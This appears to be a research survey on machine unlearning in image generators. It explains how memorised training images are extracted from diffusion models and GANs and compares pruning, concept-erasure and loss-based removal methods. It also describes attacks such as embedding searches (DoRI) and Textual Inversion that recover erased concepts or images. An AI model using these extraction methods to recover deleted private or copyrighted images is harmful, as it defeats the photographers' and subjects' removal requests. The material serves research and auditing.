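# Copying image generators and reconstructing unlearned training images after unlearning

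## Image generators, unlearning and what an attacker can hold

An image generator is a neural network trained on a large collection of pictures to produce new ones. It can sometimes reproduce particular training pictures almost exactly, including some that are private or under copyright. Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove such pictures from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. The demand for it is partly legal. The *BEND* paper (Leghettas and Püschel, 2026), which presents a method for removing many images at once, cites regulators' orders that Clearview AI delete residents' faces from a scraped database and that Everalbum delete models trained on its users' photos.

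An attacker who wants to recover the removed images may have only a web page that accepts prompts, or may have a copy of the whole model. This difference matters because of how these models make images.

### How a generator makes a picture

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of networks that train against each other. The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image in a single pass. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and returns the probability that it came from the training collection rather than from $G$. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, the 2014 paper that introduced the design, likened the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Training alternates between the two, and both steps act on the same quantity:

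$$\mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

The discriminator's steps raise the shared training objective by separating real images from generated ones, and the generator's steps lower it by producing images that the discriminator scores as real.

The generator receives no training images, only gradients from the discriminator, which are numbers that give the direction in which to move each of the generator's weights. Goodfellow and colleagues thought this might be an advantage because parts of the input are not copied directly into those weights. The discriminator does receive the real images. Developers can discard it after training, as Sun, Zhu and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Generative Models on Data* (2021). But an attacker who obtained it would have the part of the system that was trained directly on the images.

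Diffusion models, which have largely displaced GANs, work by removing noise. The standard recipe comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Take a training image $x_0$, pick a random step $t$ between 1 and $T$ (they used 1,000 steps), and mix the image with random noise $\epsilon$. At a small $t$ the picture is slightly grainy, and at $t=T$ almost nothing but noise is left. The network $\epsilon_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, receives the noisy image and the step number and predicts the noise. Training minimises the squared error of that prediction:

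$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_0,\,\epsilon}\left\|\,\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\!\left(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\;t\right)\right\|^2$$

Here $\bar\alpha_t$ is the share of signal left at step $t$, which falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ increases. To make a new picture, the sampler starts from pure noise, subtracts some of the noise the network predicts, adds back a little fresh noise, and repeats down to step 1. Unlike a GAN's generator, this network takes in the training images, and it is trained to recover each one from a noisy version.

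In a text-to-image model, a text encoder turns the prompt into a list of numbers, the text embedding, which steers every denoising step through layers known as cross-attention. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), which Stable Diffusion is based on, introduced these layers and moved the whole denoising process to a compressed version of the image. In Stable Diffusion, that version has 16,384 numbers, compared with 786,432 for a 512-by-512 colour picture. Because the embedding is just a list of numbers, anyone who runs the model themselves can feed in a list that doesn't correspond to any sentence.

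### Memorised images

In 2021 Sun and colleagues knew of no attack that had recovered training data from a GAN or a similar generative model. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nasr, Hayes and colleagues recovered training images from Stable Diffusion. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images in its training data and generated 500 pictures for each, 175 million in all. Different starting noise normally gives different pictures, so they flagged a probable copy when at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical. They then compared the flagged pictures with the training data and confirmed 94 copies under a strict pixel-distance rule. Inspection by eye brought the total to 109.

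That is about three in ten thousand, among the images most likely to leak. Most of the extracted images had at least a hundred near-duplicates in the training data, although the search favoured duplicated images from the start. Images can also leak without being duplicated. Google's Imagen, a larger model, reproduced 3 of 500 unusual images that occurred only once in its training data, as well as 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images tested. The same attack on Stable Diffusion extracted none of the 10,000 unusual images tested.

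Nasr and colleagues drew about a million samples from each of several public models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. They recovered 301 training images from the best diffusion model and 150 from a GAN of equal picture quality. Keeping the training images out of the generator, as a GAN does, seems to reduce memorisation but does not prevent it.

Here, a memorised image is one that the generator can reproduce almost exactly. Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Dori*, call this verbatim memorisation and distinguish it from template memorisation, where only part of the image recurs, such as the background or one object. Newer models train on more carefully deduplicated data and memorise less, but the main experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4 because no other model has a comprehensive public list of prompts that trigger memorised images. Much of what we know about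 unlearning memorised images therefore comes from one old model.

### What unlearning is supposed to achieve

*Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Alberti, Hasanaliyev and colleagues, 2025) starts with a training set $X$ and a subset $A$ to be removed, called the forget set. After unlearning, the model should ideally behave as if it had been trained from scratch on $X$ without $A$. A model actually trained that way is called the retrained reference, and it is the standard for judging methods that need less compute.

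The standard is hard to apply in practice. Nasr and colleagues put the cost of training one large diffusion model in the millions of dollars, so researchers can build the reference for a small collection of faces or digits but hardly for Stable Diffusion. The definition is also somewhat loose. In *On the Limitations and Prospects of Machine Unlearning for Generative AI*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) call retraining exact unlearning and define approximate unlearning as adjusting the existing model until the distribution of its outputs is close to the reference's. Two models could meet this condition and still have different weights, and someone who inspected those weights might recover the removed image from one of them. Much of the dispute about unlearning concerns this difference between matching a model's outputs and matching its weights.

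The reference also does not guarantee that a picture disappears. Alberti and colleagues ask that the model stop generating $A$ *unless* it could arrive at those images from the remaining data. Memorised pictures tend to have many near-copies, and Leghettas and Püschel observe that deleting one leaves the others in place. A model retrained on what remains might then draw almost the same picture and still meet this standard. To prevent this, whoever writes the deletion request has to find all the copies.

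For models that complete damaged pictures, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) use a different standard in *Machine Unlearning for Image-to-Image Generative Models*. They count an image as unlearned when the model cannot faithfully rebuild it from a part, and they train the model to return something close to noise instead. A retrained reference would presumably fill the gap with a plausible guess, so a model that returns noise on exactly the removed images passes their test but does not match the reference.

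All of this concerns data-point unlearning, which removes the influence of particular training images. Concept erasure aims to stop the generator from producing a whole category, style, object or person. Kowalczuk and colleagues give the example of a car. Suppose a photographer wants one copyrighted photograph of a car removed. Data-point unlearning should stop the model from producing that photograph but leave it able to draw cars, whereas concept erasure would stop it from drawing any car.

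Alberti and colleagues note that concept erasure has no equally clear reference. It is hard even to decide which images to leave out, since cars, for example, appear at the edge of many street scenes. A model can also generate an erased concept again without reproducing any training image. When Nasr and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, the result was clearly Obama but far, pixel by pixel, from every training image, and they did not count it as memorised. If a model produced such an image after Obama had supposedly been erased, the erasure would have failed, but nobody would have recovered a training photograph.

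### What the attacker holds

The weakest attacker is a customer who has access only to outputs. Such an attacker can send any prompt and collect the pictures, but cannot control the starting noise or see the weights.

Someone who has downloaded the unlearned weights can also choose the noise, insert arbitrary text embeddings, compute gradients, ask the model to denoise any image, or train it further. They can switch off safeguards that act while the model is running, such as the one in *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026), which steers each generation away from the memorised picture. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024), which recovers training images from fine-tuned models that people share online, notes that such safeguards do not weaken its attack when the full weights are accessible. Unlearning is meant to work even then,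 because it changes the weights themselves.

A stronger attacker has the model's weights from both before and after the unlearning. Each saved copy of the weights is called a checkpoint. This level of access is not unusual with openly released models, because anyone who downloaded the first release still has the old checkpoint. Changes to the new checkpoint don't affect what an attacker can extract from the old one. Comparing the two may also indicate which images somebody wanted removed. *Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-based Regularization* (2026) deals with deletion requests that arrive one after another, and a developer who published a new version after each request would give attackers more checkpoints to compare.

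Finally, an attacker can hold a copy of the removed image itself. This knowledge of the target can accompany any of the other kinds of access. An auditor has it, and so does the photographer who asked for the deletion. The knowledge can also be partial. Nasr and colleagues assumed that their attacker knew the captions of some training images, which is much less than having the pictures but still helps considerably.

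### Cloning, testing for storage, and reconstruction

A clone is a new model trained to imitate a generator, usually from its outputs alone. *Model Extraction and Defenses on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) distinguishes two goals. Accuracy extraction aims to match the images the target produces, which an attacker can do with queries alone. Fidelity extraction aims to match the real data the target was trained on. This is harder because the target imitates that data imperfectly, and the attackers in the paper also needed either some real training images or the target's discriminator.

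A storage test checks whether a model can still produce an image that the tester already has. Kowalczuk and colleagues start from the embedding of the image's caption and adjust it in 50 small steps, each of which lowers the diffusion loss on the image, then check whether the model generates it. They recovered images this way from versions of Stable Diffusion that they had first pruned, using published methods, to remove the weights thought to be responsible for memorisation. Because the search uses the image itself, it might encode the image in the embedding, so they ran the same 50 steps on training images that the model had not memorised and found that almost none came out as copies.

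Blind reconstruction means recovering a removed image without having it beforehand. Nasr and colleagues define extraction in the same way, with an algorithm that gets the model but not the image. They use the word "reconstruction" only for an attacker who has part of the image. Their experiment with partial knowledge falls between a storage test and a blind attack. They hid the left half of 100 CIFAR-10 images, had the model fill in each one 5,000 times, and kept the ten most promising results. These were closer to the original when the model had trained on that image.

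Success at one of these does not imply success at the others. A storage test follows a gradient that the tester computes from the picture, so a blind attacker, who doesn't have the picture, can't use it. The attacker also has to recognise when an output is a copy. Before unlearning, copies could be identified because the model produced them repeatedly, but any reasonably good unlearning method will suppress that repetition, at least for the original caption. An image can therefore be demonstrably present in the weights and still be out of reach for everyone who lacks it. This should reassure a patient whose scan nobody else has more than a photographer who wanted an image removed from the model.

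The reverse inference also fails. Reconstructing an image from the difference between two checkpoints does not show that the later checkpoint contains it. A clone may also match its target closely but reveal nothing about an image that never appears in the target's ordinary outputs.

Reviving an erased concept is also different from regenerating a memorised image. Kowalczuk and colleagues tried UnlearnDiffAtk, an attack designed to revive erased concepts, on the same pruned models, and it failed to regenerate the memorised images that their own search recovered. Most published attacks on unlearned generators either revive a known concept or regenerate an image the attacker already has, so they are not evidence of blind reconstruction.

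### Reading the scores

SSCD is the usual score for whether one image copies another. Pizzi, Roy and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* so that online platforms could recognise re-uploads of pictures their moderators had already judged. A network turns each image into a short list of numbers. It learns to produce similar lists for altered versions of the same picture (blurred, cropped, recompressed or with text on top) and dissimilar lists for different pictures. The score is the cosine similarity of two lists, which is 1 for a perfect match and near 0 for unrelated pictures.

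Kowalczuk and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.90 between memorised images and the images Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from their captions. For training images the model had not memorised, the average was 0.17. They count anything above 0.7 as a reproduction, which is the common choice. Leghettas and Püschel cite earlier researchers who saw significant copying above 0.5, so a score of 0.6 counts as a copy in some papers and not in others. Kowalczuk and colleagues' "memorisation rate" counts an image even if only one of ten attempts passes 0.7.

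SSCD makes mistakes in both directions. *MONET* (2026), which presents an open image dataset, uses SSCD to find near-duplicates and shows false matches between images that merely share a template. Kowalczuk and colleagues found that SSCD fails to measure template memorisation properly.

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) proposed the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) as a measure of picture quality in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. It passes two sets of images through a standard image-recognition network and compares the average and spread of the resulting features. A lower score means the sets are more alike, and blur, noise or foreign images raise it. The score also depends on the comparison set. For example, the model of Ho and colleagues scored 3.17 against its training images and 5.24 against test images. FID's main limitation here is that one picture among tens of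 thousands barely changes an average, so even an excellent score doesn't show whether a clone has inherited a particular memorised image.

SSCD and FID need to be read together. Alberti and colleagues tried to remove six celebrity faces, one at a time, from a model that began with an SSCD of 0.87 to the face and an FID of 30.3. Simply training the model to do badly on the face cut SSCD to 0.02, which alone would suggest perfect forgetting, but it also raised FID to 334.3 because the model could no longer draw much of anything. Their own method reached an SSCD of 0.36 with an FID of 25.1. They measured SSCD by adding noise to the face image itself and having the model remove it, so these numbers also come from a storage test.

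Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which a classifier finds the removed content in the output. It is used mostly in work on concept erasure. A rate of 90% for "car" means that nine in ten attempts produced an image the classifier labelled a car. It doesn't measure whether any of those cars resembles a training photograph, which is what SSCD is used for.

### Four views

Researchers disagree about what happens to the removed images, and four views recur. The first is that unlearning only blocks the usual ways of retrieving an image, which stays stored in the weights for anyone who finds another way to extract it. The second is that these failures reflect weak methods, and that a thorough enough change to the weights does remove the image. The third is that the deletion itself is the danger, because the difference between the old model and the new one can expose the data that somebody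 asked to have removed. The fourth is that a copy trained on a generator's outputs learns only what those outputs show, so it does not inherit an image that never appears in them.

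## The case that unlearned images are hidden, not removed

On this view, unlearning breaks the link between a caption and an image but leaves the image in the weights. This is plausible because many methods change the weights only until a short list of prompts no longer produces the image. Breaking the link is probably the smallest change that achieves this, and these methods don't require a larger one.

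### Erased concepts that came back in 2023

By September 2023, researchers had published seven methods for erasing a concept from Stable Diffusion. One was Erased Stable Diffusion, whose developers wrote that it permanently removed concepts from the weights and would therefore be hard to circumvent. Pham, Marshall and colleagues suspected in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) that all seven worked more like input filters. Developers had tested the methods with the concept's name and related prompts, so a model could pass by no longer responding to those words.

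To test whether the concepts were really gone, Pham and colleagues used Textual Inversion, a technique normally used to teach a model a new word. The experimenter adds a made-up word to the vocabulary, freezes the model and adjusts only the list of numbers that stands for the word, until the model, given that word, is good at removing noise from a handful of example pictures. Pham and colleagues did this on the erased models with examples from an image search. If a concept were really gone, it should be hard to find a new word that brings it back.

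The erased concept came back in most cases. For ten kinds of object, a classifier recognised the erased object in 10% of pictures when the prompt named it and in 58% when the prompt used the learned word, compared with 78% for the original model. For the faces of Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie, the rate rose from 8% to about two-thirds. These averages slightly overstate the attack's success, because two of the seven methods only steer the sampling and leave the weights unchanged, so they could not have removed anything. For the five methods that change the weights, the object rates average 4% with the object's name and 50% with the learned word.

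The attack by Pham and colleagues had uneven results, although they conclude that it fully circumvents all seven methods. Against one method, Forget-Me-Not, the learned words produced recognisable parachutes 93% of the time and French horns 59% of the time, but no churches or English springer spaniels. Those two concepts may have been removed, or the search may have failed to find words that produce them.

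Two further results support the view that the concepts were hidden. Words learned on an erased model also worked on the original Stable Diffusion, which suggests that the erased model still represented the concept in much the same way. Pham and colleagues tested whether a learned word can make a model generate something that wasn't in its training data. They trained two small models on handwritten digits, leaving one digit out of the second model's data, and the technique worked much worse for the missing digit.

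All of this concerns concepts rather than particular training images. Other researchers have searched for text prompts that make models produce prohibited content again after erasure, and their success rates vary widely between erasure methods.

### Pruning away a memorised image

In 2024 two groups proposed to delete actual memorised images from Stable Diffusion by switching off the few weights that seemed responsible for them.

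Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, looked in the cross-attention layers, where the prompt influences the picture. One part of each layer, the value mapping, turns the text embedding into the signal that reaches the image. For each neuron $i$ in these mappings they measured the mean activation $\mu_i$ and its standard deviation $\sigma_i$ over ordinary prompts. They then calculated how unusual the neuron's activation $a_i(y)$ was for a memorised caption $y$:

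$$z_i(y)=\frac{a_i(y)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

NeMo first switches off every neuron whose activation is more than five standard deviations from its mean, then checks whether the memorisation persists. The check is quick because a memorised caption makes the first denoising step look much the same whatever the starting noise, so NeMo only has to compare that step across several starts. If the steps are still too alike, NeMo lowers the threshold by a quarter of a standard deviation and also switches off the most active neurons in each layer. This also switches off many neurons that aren't responsible for the memorisation, so NeMo switches neurons back on, first a layer at a time and then one at a time, and keeps off only those that would bring the memorisation back.

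A median of four neurons remained for each verbatim-memorised image, and just one remained for 28 of the images. Switching off these neurons cut the typical SSCD score against the training image from 0.83 to 0.09. Switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers did almost nothing. Two neurons, one linked to pictures of people and the other to podcast covers, accounted for 17% of the verbatim-memorised captions.

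Four neurons can hardly store a photograph. Hintersdorf and colleagues wrote that these neurons trigger the copying and that other parts of the network carry it out. If so, switching off the neurons would leave the parts that make the copy intact.

The other group, Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace*, adapted Wanda, a technique for shrinking language models. Wanda scores each weight by its size multiplied by the strength of the input it acts on:

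$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\cdot\|Z_j\|_2$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is the weight and $Z_j$ contains the values of its input over a set of memorised captions. Chavhan and colleagues applied this score to the feed-forward layers, which process the image after the text has acted on it. They took the top 1% of weights in each row and set to zero those that scored higher for memorised captions than for an empty prompt.

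Chavhan and colleagues found largely the same weights using different batches of ten memorised captions, so they concluded that memorisation sits in one small region that many images share. They also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on a small collection in which 100 pictures appeared 50 times each, then ran the attack from *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*. It correctly identified eight of the 100 pictures before pruning and none afterwards. But the attack prompts the model and looks for repeated outputs, and pruning is meant to stop prompts from producing those outputs.

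### Looking for another way in

Kowalczuk and colleagues looked for other routes. All five authors of the NeMo paper are among the six authors of *Finding Dori*, so they were partly testing their own earlier claim. Their attack, DoRI (short for Discovery of Retained Images), leaves the pruned weights $\theta'$ as they are and changes only the text embedding $y$. Each step mixes the known image $x$ with fresh noise $\epsilon$ at a random noise level $t$ and moves the embedding in the direction that reduces the pruned model's error:

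$$y^{(i+1)}=y^{(i)}-\eta\,\nabla_{y}\,\mathcal{L}\big(x,\epsilon,y^{(i)},t,\theta'\big)$$

The step size is $\eta$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the diffusion loss used to train the model. Because the noise changes at every step, the search tends to find an embedding that produces the image from any starting noise, as the original caption did before unlearning.

The main experiments used 500 captions known to trigger memorised images in Stable Diffusion 1.4. For 112 of them the model copies the whole image, and for the other 388 it copies a template. The table gives the memorisation rate for the 112, along with the results of a smaller test on 32 images from Stable Diffusion 2.0.

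| Pruned model | Rate with the original caption | Rate after 50 steps of DoRI |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, NeMo | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, Wanda | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, NeMo | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, Wanda | 0.00 | 0.53 |

The rate on Stable Diffusion 1.4 was 0.98 before pruning, so DoRI undid NeMo completely. A single step brought the rate back to 0.73. DoRI was slower against Wanda, with a rate of 0.02 after one step and about 0.5 after 25. Since DoRI almost never copies images that the model had not memorised, the copied images probably did not come from the embeddings alone.

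The evidence on template memorisation is weaker. Kowalczuk and colleagues scored the foreground of template-memorised images separately, and DoRI raised the rate from zero to 0.35 after NeMo and to 0.24 after Wanda.

They also tested DoRI on two of the concept-erasure methods from 2023, Erased Stable Diffusion and Concept Ablation, after using them to remove the 112 images. They ran both methods for at least ten times as long as the developers had. With the original captions, the memorisation rate was 0.11 for Erased Stable Diffusion and 0.29 for Concept Ablation, but DoRI raised these to 0.98 and 0.97. Kowalczuk and colleagues suggest that these methods fail because they train against one prompt, or reworded versions of it, and leave every other trigger intact. The data-point method of Alberti and colleagues did better, but DoRI still recovered 39% of the images.

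More pruning did not solve the problem for NeMo. Kowalczuk and colleagues repeated the method five times, each time feeding it the embeddings that had just bypassed it. By the last round those embeddings no longer worked, but a new search still recovered 99% of the images.

Pruning more weights with Wanda made the images harder to recover. DoRI recovered 54% of them after 2% of the weights in the affected layers were removed, 8% after 5%, and only 1% after 10%. But heavier pruning also reduced picture quality, with FID rising from about 17 at the usual 1% to 37 at 10%. The damage was especially clear when the model was prompted with reworded versions of the memorised captions, so pruning had also harmed its ability to draw the people and things in those images. Kowalczuk and colleagues later removed nearly all the images without this damage by fine-tuning the whole model. The "hidden" view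 therefore describes light pruning well, but it does not hold for all unlearning.

DoRI tests whether a model still stores a given image. It does not reconstruct unknown images, and it needs the model's full weights. Kowalczuk and colleagues present it as an assessment tool, not a real-world attack. They also suggest that easy recovery could be evidence that an image was in the training data, which might interest a photographer who suspects that somebody used their picture without permission.

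### Whether a memorised image has a location

Both pruning methods assume that the weights responsible for a memorised image form a small, identifiable set. Kowalczuk and colleagues dispute this with evidence from the text embeddings, the network's activations and the weights themselves.

DoRI searched for embeddings that reproduce one memorised image, starting from 100 random points far from the image's caption. All 100 searches succeeded. The embeddings they found were close to their starting points and slightly farther apart from one another than those points had been. Starting from the captions of 100 unrelated images gave much the same result. An unlearning method that neutralises only the caption and nearby embeddings therefore leaves working triggers almost everywhere else.

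An attacker guessing at random would probably not find a trigger. There are triggers near every starting point, but reaching one requires a gradient computed from the image. When Kowalczuk and colleagues ran the random-start search on all the images, a single step reproduced none of them from either pruned model. After ten steps, the reproduction rate for NeMo was 0.79.

Next they fixed the starting noise, fed the network the 100 triggers for the one image, and measured how far apart its activations were at the first denoising step. The distances were about as large as those between activations for the captions of 100 *different* memorised images. They were slightly smaller in Wanda's layers, but still substantial. This matters because NeMo and Wanda both use activations to decide what to prune.

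If different triggers produce different activations, each of the two methods should select different weights for different triggers of the same image, and both did. Kowalczuk and colleagues measured the overlap between two selections as the number of weights in both divided by the number in either. For Wanda, the overlap was below 0.6 in most layers. For NeMo, it was about 0.6 in the first layer, where NeMo finds most of its neurons, which is much the same as for captions of different images. NeMo's overlap was above 0.8 in every other layer, but in three of the seven layers it typically selected nothing, and two empty selections count as perfect agreement.

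That last comparison weakens NeMo's claim more than Wanda's. If a few neurons were specific to one image, the neurons identified from different triggers for that image should overlap more than those identified from captions of unrelated images. A region shared by all memorised images, as Chavhan and colleagues proposed, would produce similar overlap in both cases. The problem with their proposal is that most of the images could still be generated after the region was removed.

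These experiments are strong evidence against a single trigger that one could find and remove. They are weaker evidence that the image is spread across the model, since many different inputs could still retrieve an image stored in one small part of it. The activations differed in the other layers too, but Kowalczuk and colleagues compared weights only in the layers where NeMo and Wanda operate. They accept that memorisation might be local elsewhere, for example in the self-attention or convolutional layers. Hintersdorf and colleagues had tried switching off neurons in the convolutional layers, but this did not reduce the copying. Nobody has found one small part of the model that stores the image, though these experiments do not rule it out.

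### Filling in forgotten pictures

Some image generators take no text, so unlearning cannot hide an image in them by cutting its link to a caption. In *RUB*, a set of tests for unlearned models, Xuan and Li (2025) attacked a model that fills in masked parts of pictures. The model was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and they tried two methods to make it unlearn 100 classes of object. The method by Li and colleagues trains the model to return something close to noise, while SalUn concentrates its changes on the weights that matter most for the forget set. Afterwards the model filled the gaps in pictures from those classes with grey or noise but still completed pictures from other classes.

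The attacker searches for an altered input $\delta$ that makes the unlearned model $f_u$ behave as the original model $f$ did on the masked picture $x$:

$$\arg\min_{\delta}\; D\big[f_u(\delta),\,f(x)\big]$$

$D$ measures the difference between the two outputs, for example as a mean squared error. The target is the original model's completion, not the real photograph. Each step shifts the input values slightly to bring the two outputs closer together. In the stricter version of the test, no value may move by more than 8 on a scale of 255.

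Even this attack brought the unlearned models' outputs close to the original model's. After unlearning with Li and colleagues' method, the model's completions of forgotten pictures differed from the original model's by an average of 7.6 intensity levels per colour value. The attack reduced this difference to 0.3. For SalUn, it reduced the difference from 18.5 to 1.6. The attack also lowered FID on the forgotten classes from 306 to 114 for Li and colleagues' method and from 331 to 134 for SalUn, compared with 103 for the original model.

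Such a small change to the input probably could not describe the missing part of a picture, so most of the detail presumably came from the weights. The training objective may explain how the change recovers that detail. To return noise for only the forgotten classes, a model has to distinguish them from the rest, and a small disturbance might disrupt that distinction and restore the old behaviour.

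However, small, carefully chosen changes can greatly alter a neural network's output, and Xuan and Li had no reference model retrained without the forgotten classes for this task, so we can't tell whether such a model would have been just as easy to steer. Their experiments on image classifiers show why this matters. When they removed a whole class from a CIFAR-10 classifier, the attack never made the retrained reference recognise it, but a model they had only fine-tuned on the remaining data went from recognising 21% of the forgotten images to nearly 100%. When they removed individual images instead, the retrained reference already classified 94% of them correctly, because it had learned from similar pictures. The attack raised this to almost 100% as well, so in that setting a successful attack is not evidence that anything remained.

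The image-completion experiment removed whole classes, so it is closer to the case in which the reference resisted. It is also another storage test, because the attacker has the forgotten pictures and the original model, and could get the same completions by running that model. The attack recovers the original model's guess at the masked region, which may not match the photograph.

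## The case that images can be removed from a trained generator

People who build removal methods can accept all of these attack results and still think removal is possible. NeMo switched off a few neurons, and the concept-erasure methods of 2023 trained against one prompt or a few rewordings of it. Neither approach penalised the model for being able to produce the picture in other ways, so it is not surprising that attacks recovered the picture. On this view, the problem is the objective, the quantity that an unlearning method minimises. Later methods have better objectives, and some make images much harder to recover, although few developers have tested their own methods against a determined attacker.

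### Early unlearning in GANs

Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Adversarial Networks Unlearning*, presented what they describe as the first method for making a GAN forget chosen images or a whole class. A GAN's generator maps similar lists of random numbers to similar pictures, so deleting one picture leaves a gap that must be filled, and they used a substitute image. They also trained the discriminator to give forgotten images a fixed score far below that of the training images. They did not use the score it gives to unseen images because the discriminator of StyleGAN2, a well-known GAN, scored training and test images much alike. Between these steps, they trained on images to be kept, or on the original model's behaviour, to preserve the rest of what the GAN had learned.

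On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the method was up to 185 times faster than retraining, and on CIFAR-10 it was up to 284 times faster. Sun and colleagues checked that it worked using membership inference, which guesses whether an image was in the training data but does not recover it. One of their measures was how well the discriminator's scores separate forgotten images from the rest. That is a weak test because they had trained the discriminator to produce this separation. A discriminator retrained without a forgotten image would probably score it like any other unseen picture, so an unusually low score might reveal that somebody had asked for its deletion.

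### Subtracting an image from the training loss

The simplest way to remove images from a diffusion model is to continue training it on the remaining images and hope that it forgets the others, called the forget set. This is slow because the model already does well on the remaining images, so more training on them changes its behaviour little near the forget set. Training the model to do badly on the forget set is fast but ruins the pictures it generates. Alberti and colleagues combined the two approaches in a loss called Subtracted Importance Sampled Scores (SISS).

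Let $L_S$ be the average diffusion loss over a set of images $S$. If the training set $X$ has $n$ images and the forget set $A$ has $k$, the loss on the remaining images is

$$L_{X\setminus A}(\theta)=\frac{n}{n-k}\,L_X(\theta)-\frac{k}{n-k}\,L_A(\theta)$$

Training on the remaining images is equivalent to training on all the images while subtracting the forget set's contribution. SISS multiplies the subtracted part by $1+s$, where $s > 0$, to speed up forgetting.

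Computing both parts separately would take two passes through the network at every step. SISS needs only one. It picks a training image $x$ and a forget image $a$, then makes a single noisy picture $m$, which comes from $x$ half the time and from $a$ the other half. The network's one prediction for $m$ enters both parts of the loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{n}{n-k}\,r_x\,\big\|\epsilon_x-\epsilon_\theta(m,t)\big\|^2-(1+s)\,\frac{k}{n-k}\,r_a\,\big\|\epsilon_a-\epsilon_\theta(m,t)\big\|^2\right]$$

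Here $\epsilon_x$ is the noise that would have turned $x$ into $m$, and $\epsilon_a$ is the noise that would have turned $a$ into $m$. The weights $r_x$ and $r_a$ correct for using the same picture $m$ for both, which is the "importance sampling" in the name. For example, $r_a$ is close to zero when $m$ could hardly have come from $a$. Alberti and colleagues adjust $s$ so that the forgetting part of the gradient is about a tenth the size of the keeping part, which stops the subtraction from outweighing the rest of the gradient.

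One of their experiments was small enough to include a retrained reference. They trained a model on handwritten digits, with a picture of a T-shirt mixed in at a rate of 1%, and then made it forget the T-shirt. The last column of the table shows the T-shirt's negative log-likelihood under each model, where a higher number means the T-shirt is less probable.

| Model | T-shirts among generated pictures | Improbability of the T-shirt |
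|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.74% | 1.00 |
| Further training on the digits | 0.04% | 1.19 |
| SISS | 0% | 8.09 |
| Retrained without the T-shirt | 0% | 6.17 |

Further training removed about 95% of the T-shirts from the output but hardly changed the probability the model assigned to the picture. This fits the "hidden" view, and a count of T-shirts alone would have made the removal look almost complete. SISS changed both measures, which suggests that it did more than hide the T-shirt. It also made the T-shirt less probable than it is for a model that never saw one. Alberti and colleagues count this as an improvement on retraining, but if the aim is to match the retrained reference, SISS overshot.

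Stable Diffusion was harder because many memorised captions produce almost nothing except the memorised picture, which leaves no examples of what the model should draw instead. Alberti and colleagues edited each caption by hand until it produced both copies and other pictures. For a caption about a young hippo, two stray apostrophes were enough. They then generated 128 pictures per caption and sorted them into copies to forget and others to keep. They counted a run as successful if none of 16 new pictures was a copy and average picture quality stayed above a threshold throughout. SISS succeeded on almost 90% of the 45 captions.

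The original tests of SISS did not include an adversarial attack. DoRI later recovered 39% of the images, which Kowalczuk and colleagues consider a failure, and it certainly is one for a photographer whose picture is among them. But the same search, which had completely defeated NeMo, did not recover the other 61%, even though SISS includes no training against such searches. A better objective seems to have made a real difference.

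Alberti and colleagues add that their method may not be enough to satisfy copyright law, because the unlearning process itself uses the copyrighted image.

### Redirecting the denoising

Shi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ReTrack*, object to the subtraction in SISS because it pulls the model away from what retraining would produce. They kept the training goal of ordinary retraining and changed where the training takes place. ReTrack adds noise to the forget image $a$ to make a noisy picture $x_t$, then trains the model to denoise it as though it had come from one of the remaining images $r$:

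$$\mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_t}\left[\sum_{r} w_t(x_t\mid r)\,\Big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\frac{x_t-\gamma_t r}{\sigma_t}\Big\|^2\right]$$

The fraction is the noise that would have turned $r$ into $x_t$, where $\gamma_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the amounts of image and noise at step $t$. The weight $w_t$ is larger for images that could more easily have produced $x_t$. In effect, this trains the model to treat a noisy version of the forgotten photograph as a noisy version of some similar photograph. Shi and colleagues prove that the full sum is equivalent to ordinary training on the remaining images. In practice they use only the ten nearest neighbours and mix in some ordinary training to protect the rest of the model.

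The ReTrack paper tested its method on ten celebrity faces, one at a time, by adding noise to each face and having the unlearned model remove the noise. The average SSCD fell from 0.88 to 0.41 with ReTrack and to 0.50 with SISS, and ReTrack's picture quality was slightly better. On Stable Diffusion, the paper generated pictures from the prompt whose image had been removed. It searched for no other trigger, so it ran no attack in the sense of the DoRI experiments.

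They also reported a fall from 0.54 to 0.37 on ten CIFAR-10 images, but this is very weak evidence of removal because the original model had hardly memorised those images. Leghettas and Püschel ran the same test on 500 CIFAR-10 images that the original model had never seen and got 0.52.

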